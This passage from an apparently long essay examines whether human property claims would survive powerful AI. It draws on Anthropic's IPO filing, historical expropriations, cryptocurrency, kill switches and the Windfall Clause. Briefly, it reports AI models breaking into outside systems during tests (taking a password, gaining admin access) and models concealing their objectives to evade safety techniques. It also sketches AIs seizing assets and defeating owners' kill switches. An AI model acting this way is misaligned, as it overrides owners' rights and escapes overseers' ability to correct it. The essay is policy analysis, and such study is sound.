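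Borretti's premise may also be wrong. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, notes that David Ricardo came to fear mass unemployment from the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over the jobs he worried about, yet in 2026 the employment rate of Americans of prime working age was higher than it had ever been except in 2000. But Borretti asks what would follow if machines could do everything, which the machines Ricardo feared could not.

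In Borretti's account, the people running the state are the last to lose power. They lose it because they are slower than AIs, and a state that waits for them loses wars. He quotes Dean Ball, who works on AI policy at OpenAI, comparing such a period to the swelling of a dying star. Ball had introduced the idea that machines are about to become the main actors as something he doesn't necessarily believe. If Borretti is right about this stage, the generals on Raytheon's board would be no more secure than the shareholders were.

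### A tax and a taking

Parliament in 1949 and the government in Borretti's war both take most of what some owners have, so the amount taken doesn't distinguish a tax from a seizure. In 1952 West Germany's parliament imposed a levy of half of people's net wealth above an allowance, valued as of June 1948, to help those who had lost homes and property because of the war. Owners had until 1979 to pay, so most could pay largely out of income and keep their houses and businesses. They knew the rate, could dispute their assessments in court, and could vote against the government that had set the levy.

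Russian owners have much less to rely on. In June 2026, the state confiscated assets linked to the jailed billionaire Vadim Moshkovich, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026). The seizure appears to be the largest in a recent wave. Other Russian businessmen can't use a published rate to calculate what they will owe, and they have little prospect of defeating the state in court or voting out the government.

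Some writers deny that a tax passed by voters infringes property. The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that nobody has a prior right to income before tax, because there would be no companies, banks or secure titles without a government that taxes. In their view, people own whatever a fair legal system leaves them. Piketty uses history to support a related view, which McGaughey (2021) summarises in *From ‘Capital and Ideology’ to ‘Democracy and Evidence’* as a circle in which ideology shapes the laws and institutions that create inequality, and inequality then strengthens the ideology. On this view, earlier political decisions created the shareholder's claim, and a parliament that taxes it heavily is using the same power, so the steep capital tax that Trammell and Patel want would be consistent with how property law is meant to work.

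The legal scholar Richard Epstein disagrees, arguing in *Takings* (1985) that the American Constitution's ban on taking property without compensation should also rule out progressive taxes, since a majority can rob a minority as thoroughly as a king can. The two sides differ over whether ownership exists before the state, which no evidence about AI will settle. But they could agree that an owner is safer when the people who set a tax also have to pay it and may lose office over it.

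A legislature of AIs could satisfy Murphy and Nagel's critics on every point of procedure and still fail that test. If AIs could vote and outnumbered humans a thousand to one, they could debate the levy on the family's plot in public, apply it to all owners and let the family appeal. But if they refunded one another's payments, they wouldn't bear the cost, and the family could never outvote them. The family would be about as helpless as a Russian businessman, even though every official it dealt with had followed the law.

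## Can claims on capital be made harder to disregard?

OpenAI used to advise investors, in the operating agreement of its subsidiary OpenAI Global, LLC, to invest "in the spirit of a donation", according to an interview by 80,000 Hours. The company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. The agreement added that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", meaning a world with artificial general intelligence.

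Money might matter less once AI systems hold decisive force, either because machines have made everything cheap or because nobody honours people's claims any more. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts, as Trammell and Patel do, that capital will matter more once AI replaces labour, which is a reason to own some. But it also predicts that AI will entrench whoever is already powerful and leave society with less incentive to care about humans, so there is reason to doubt that human owners would keep what they had.

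### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The risk factors run to almost 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and concentrate power and wealth. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company also expects AI to change the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did.

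Ordinary investors in Anthropic get little control over the company. Under the structure described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' share carries any right to the company's profits or assets. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic warns that the trust may act against other shareholders' economic interests.

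Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the company's prospectus. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the prospectus may have missed a cheaper kind of seizure. If a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, with one vote per share, the government can seize the whole company for $200 million, or seize 51 percent of the shares for $102 million and control it. At Anthropic, it could seize just the shares that carry control. It would owe fair compensation, but that could be low because these shares have no claim on the company's wealth.

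Suppose a court decided that control was worth 5 percent of Anthropic's target valuation of $1.4 trillion. The government would pay $70 billion, presumably to the trust and the founders. Other investors would keep their shares in a company that the government now ran, and might get no compensation for the shares' lost value. Porcaro expects these investors to sue, and thinks that engineers might leave and that a court might be sceptical of such a novel method. Still, the method is a good example of how someone could gain control of a company without taking most of its shares.

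A government may not even need control of the company. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Anthropic had refused to supply them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If it did not accept, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide them. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the law is ambiguous enough to help either side, depending on exactly what the government demands. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. Shareholders can at least still take such disputes to court.

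### What it would take to ignore each kind of claim

Some claims are easier to disregard than others, and some are easier to disregard quietly.

| Claim | What disregarding it would take | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in an AI developer | Redirecting the company or editing its register | Other shareholders, staff, courts |
| Land | Occupying it | Residents, neighbours |
| Government bonds | Not paying, or paying in money that buys less | Other lenders, courts |
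| Assets held abroad | Persuading or defeating a foreign state | That state |
| Cryptographic tokens | Getting the owner's key, or getting the network to change its records | Other users |

Shares in an AI developer are unusual because the company's own product might become the enforcer of shareholders' rights. The share register is also only as secure as the computers that hold it. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, and changed system settings. A shareholder with independent records could prove tampering, but would still need someone to act on the proof.

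To seize land, a force has to go there and remove anyone who lives on it. Neighbours will see this, which makes it easier for them to agree that someone has broken the rules. Land is therefore somewhat safer than shares against a state that still worries about public opinion, but not against an AI that can occupy it with machines and has nothing to fear from the neighbours.

To disregard its bonds, a government only has to stop paying some or all of what it owes. In 1933 the US Congress cancelled the promise in many government bonds to pay in gold, and by early 1934 a dollar was worth 41 percent less gold. John Perry, who held one of the bonds, sued. In 1935 the Supreme Court agreed that the government had no right to break its promise but ruled that Perry couldn't collect damages.

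Holding assets abroad means relying on a different enforcer. After Venezuela took a gold mine from the Canadian company Crystallex, an international tribunal awarded the company $1.2 billion. Venezuela didn't pay voluntarily, but American courts let Crystallex pursue Citgo, a Venezuelan-owned refiner in the United States. But Western governments froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Spreading property over several countries protects an owner fairly well if those countries remain about equally strong, but not if one AI or one state can overrule them all.

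### What cryptography protects

Cryptographic tokens such as bitcoin seem to avoid the need for an enforcer. The owner has a private key, a secret number that her software uses to sign payments. Thousands of computers keep copies of the ledger and reject any payment without a valid signature. A clerk can't delete her entry, and nobody can spend her coins without the key unless the cryptography or the software has a flaw.

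But someone can seize the key or kidnap the owner. In 2022 American investigators found the keys to about 94,000 stolen bitcoin in a suspect's online storage account and seized the coins, then worth $3.6 billion. In January 2025 kidnappers in France demanded a ransom for David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing keys, and cut off one of his fingers before police freed him.

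Users can also agree to change the ledger. In 2016 a thief drained about 3.6 million units of the currency ether from an investment fund called the DAO. Most users of Ethereum, the network that records ether, switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money to the investors. A minority kept the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. The ledger is therefore a coordination equilibrium too. If AIs ran most of the computers and did most of the trading, they could move to a version without human accounts, leaving people with coins that nobody wanted.

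Tokens that represent other property have a further weakness, because cryptography can secure a record of ownership but can't make anyone act on it. If a company issued its shares as tokens, the ledger would give the woman with a thousand shares excellent proof that she owned them, but the servers in the data centre would keep running for whoever controlled the building.

### Giving more people a stake

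Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a way to increase the number of people who would object if claims on capital were disregarded. Private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom compares this with a secret national project like the Manhattan Project, and with international bodies such as the physics laboratory CERN. His proposal has the advantage of using existing corporate law and stock markets. Countries that held shares would also have less reason to fear or sabotage the leading developer.

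Foreign shareholders' protection depends on what their governments can do to the country where the developer is based. Suppose that country could gain 100 units by cancelling all foreign shares, and that 20 other countries could each impose a loss of 10 by cutting off trade. It would lose 200, so it would leave the shares alone. If AI let it make most of what it used to import, each of the others might be able to impose a loss of only 4, or 80 in total, and it would gain by cancelling the shares. Retaliating would also hurt the other countries, so some might leave it to the rest. And the country could easily exclude foreigners while letting domestic shareholders keep everything.

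A government could instead give its citizens a stake in capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) surveys the main proposals and ranks them by how much control over capital people would get. A universal basic income gives them the least, because the state only sends them money. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on its citizens' behalf, and can vote them and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares directly.

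Alaska's experience shows why this order matters. The state's oil-revenue fund pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because the dividend needed a new appropriation, like any other spending. The fund still had its assets, but residents had no individual right to the income from those assets.

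Direct ownership has its own problems. Russia gave its citizens vouchers in 1992 to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people soon sold them for very little. Trammell and Ho note that a scheme might restrict sales for this reason. They also suggest that the state could instead give citizens cash, which they could spend on shares if they thought ownership was safer. But people might save too little, and wide ownership may protect people besides the owner, as some of the American Founders thought wide gun ownership did.

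Wide ownership seems likely to deter a government that still needs its people from disregarding claims on capital. At the moment, a politician could attack shareholders with the support of the many Americans who own no shares. If everybody owned some, everybody would stand to lose from such an attack. But this deterrent depends on people being able to act on their objections, and a state with an AI army could disregard their claims even if all its citizens objected.

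Trammell and Ho think this kind of fear may be too fatalistic. Every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour the economy doesn't value much, especially the old. The rich in effect organise to stop each other from cheating on taxes, by paying for a legal system that would punish any of them who did. So the payments could continue for a very long time. But a shock or a new agreement among the rich could end them, and a single party with decisive force wouldn't need anyone else's agreement to do so.

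### Owners with a kill switch

In the most drastic arrangement Trammell and Ho describe, citizens who own equipment or buildings could use an attached device to shut them down or even destroy them. They offer this as an extreme illustration and acknowledge that it could be very dangerous for critical infrastructure. Owners of robots could use such a switch to withdraw their capital, much as striking workers withdraw their labour. Unlike a share certificate or token, the switch acts on the asset itself, so the owner doesn't need a court.

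Suppose a data centre is worth 100 units to an AI that seizes it intact and 20 if the owner shuts it down in time with a remote switch. If the AI would get 50 by respecting her claim, it does better to seize the data centre unless the switch works at least 62.5 percent of the time. An AI good at finding flaws in software might well make the switch less reliable than that.

The owner also has to be willing to use the switch. Suppose the AI offers her 5 units a year instead of 50, and promises to stop paying if she shuts the data centre down. She is better off accepting. The switch may therefore save her from losing all her income but not from losing most of it, unless she is angry enough to press it anyway or it works automatically. An owner with one of a million switches, each controlling a few servers, would have an even weaker threat, since the AI could easily do without her servers.

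### A promise made before the profits arrive

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers sign a contract now to give away part of any profits they later make that are enormous relative to the world economy. Suppose a developer promised half of its annual profits above 1 percent of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion. If the developer made $5.2 trillion in a year, it would owe about $2 trillion, or some $240 for every person on Earth.

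Developers may readily sign a clause promising to give away part of their gains, because its expected cost is low when they sign. If five firms each have a one in five chance of making 100 units, promising to give away half costs each an average of 10. The firm that makes the 100 units would save 50 by breaking its promise. A court could make it pay, so the clause might work quite well against a company that was merely very rich. If the company's AI held decisive force, the people it owed would have no way to collect.

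OpenAI's history suggests that such promises can weaken well before then. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes an estimate that if AGI made OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent.

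The change may have been defensible, since the caps had made it harder to raise money and the Foundation still appoints and can replace the company's whole board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But the nonprofit's intended beneficiaries had no vote on giving up its share. The change also happened while courts and regulators were still much stronger than OpenAI, and their involvement may be why the Foundation kept as much as it did.

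A developer could also hand over shares early instead of promising profits later. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Once a fund has the shares, the company can't quietly withhold them, though the fund then faces the same risks as any other shareholder.

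### Why the timing matters

Each of these proposals relies on someone who could later be too weak to help. Bostrom's relies on foreign governments, public funds rely on voters, and the Windfall Clause relies on a court. The proposals can still be worth adopting if they change what the future enforcer will be like, or stop anyone from gaining decisive force. Foreign shareholders could demand inspections as a condition of investing. A public fund could use its votes to oppose giving one person sole command of a company's models. Legislators could require law-following AI before officials come to depend on other kinds of AI.

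The people asking for a commitment also need time to check it, for instance by testing whether an AI respects property titles while they can still retrain it if it doesn't. Such testing may become harder even before any AI has decisive force. Anthropic says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

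Insurance doesn't remove the need to act early. Companies can insure against expropriation in foreign countries, but someone still has to enforce the policy. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that lost its own property in the same event couldn't pay claims.

### What market prices can reveal

Investors should pay less for claims they fear an enforcer would disregard. If a share will pay $5 a year forever and investors want a return of 5 percent, it is worth $100. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year that the payments stop for good, it is worth only $70. But if investors expect the dividend to grow by just over 2 percent a year while it lasts, the price is $100 again. The high price of an AI company could therefore mean that investors see little danger, or that they see substantial danger but expect enough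 growth to offset it.

Fear of losing property should also affect how much people save. Some will spend their money while they can, and others will save more in case they lose part of it. Simon Johnson, John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff surveyed new firms in five post-communist countries for *Property Rights and Finance* (2002) and found that those with less secure property reinvested less of their profits, even when they could get bank loans. Joel Slemrod found in 1986 that Americans had saved less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. That threat is closer to the threat of losing everything at once, but so much else changed over the decades he studied that his result isn't very strong evidence.

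Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that people have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, so either expectation should raise long-term real interest rates. Fear of expropriation could have a similar effect. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields usually fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They interpret this as investors expecting slower growth in consumption, or thinking extreme outcomes less likely. The fall in yields gives no sign that fear of expropriation is growing, but it can't rule that out, because frightened investors may also buy government bonds for safety.

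Markets are worst at pricing the possibility that all claims fail together. A trader who expects this could bet against the shares of every AI company. If she were right, her winnings would be an entry in a broker's database, and nobody would have to pay her. She has little reason to make the bet, so her opinion hardly affects the price.

We can learn more from differences between prices, because the owner of the safer claim expects to collect. If investors began to worry about foreigners losing their shares, an identical share that only Americans could hold should become more expensive. Porcaro notes that non-voting shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, trade at only a slight discount to voting shares. So investors currently pay little extra for a say in how a leading AI company is run, perhaps because the founders would outvote them anyway.

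Even a large, well-informed market can keep valuing a claim after the enforcer has rejected it. In February 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsar's debts, much of which French savers held. John Landon-Lane and Kim Oosterlinck found that Russian bonds kept trading in Paris at surprisingly high prices. Buyers could hope that the Bolsheviks would lose the civil war or agree to negotiate, or that the French government would pay instead. In 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the matter, a tiny fraction of what the savers had lent.
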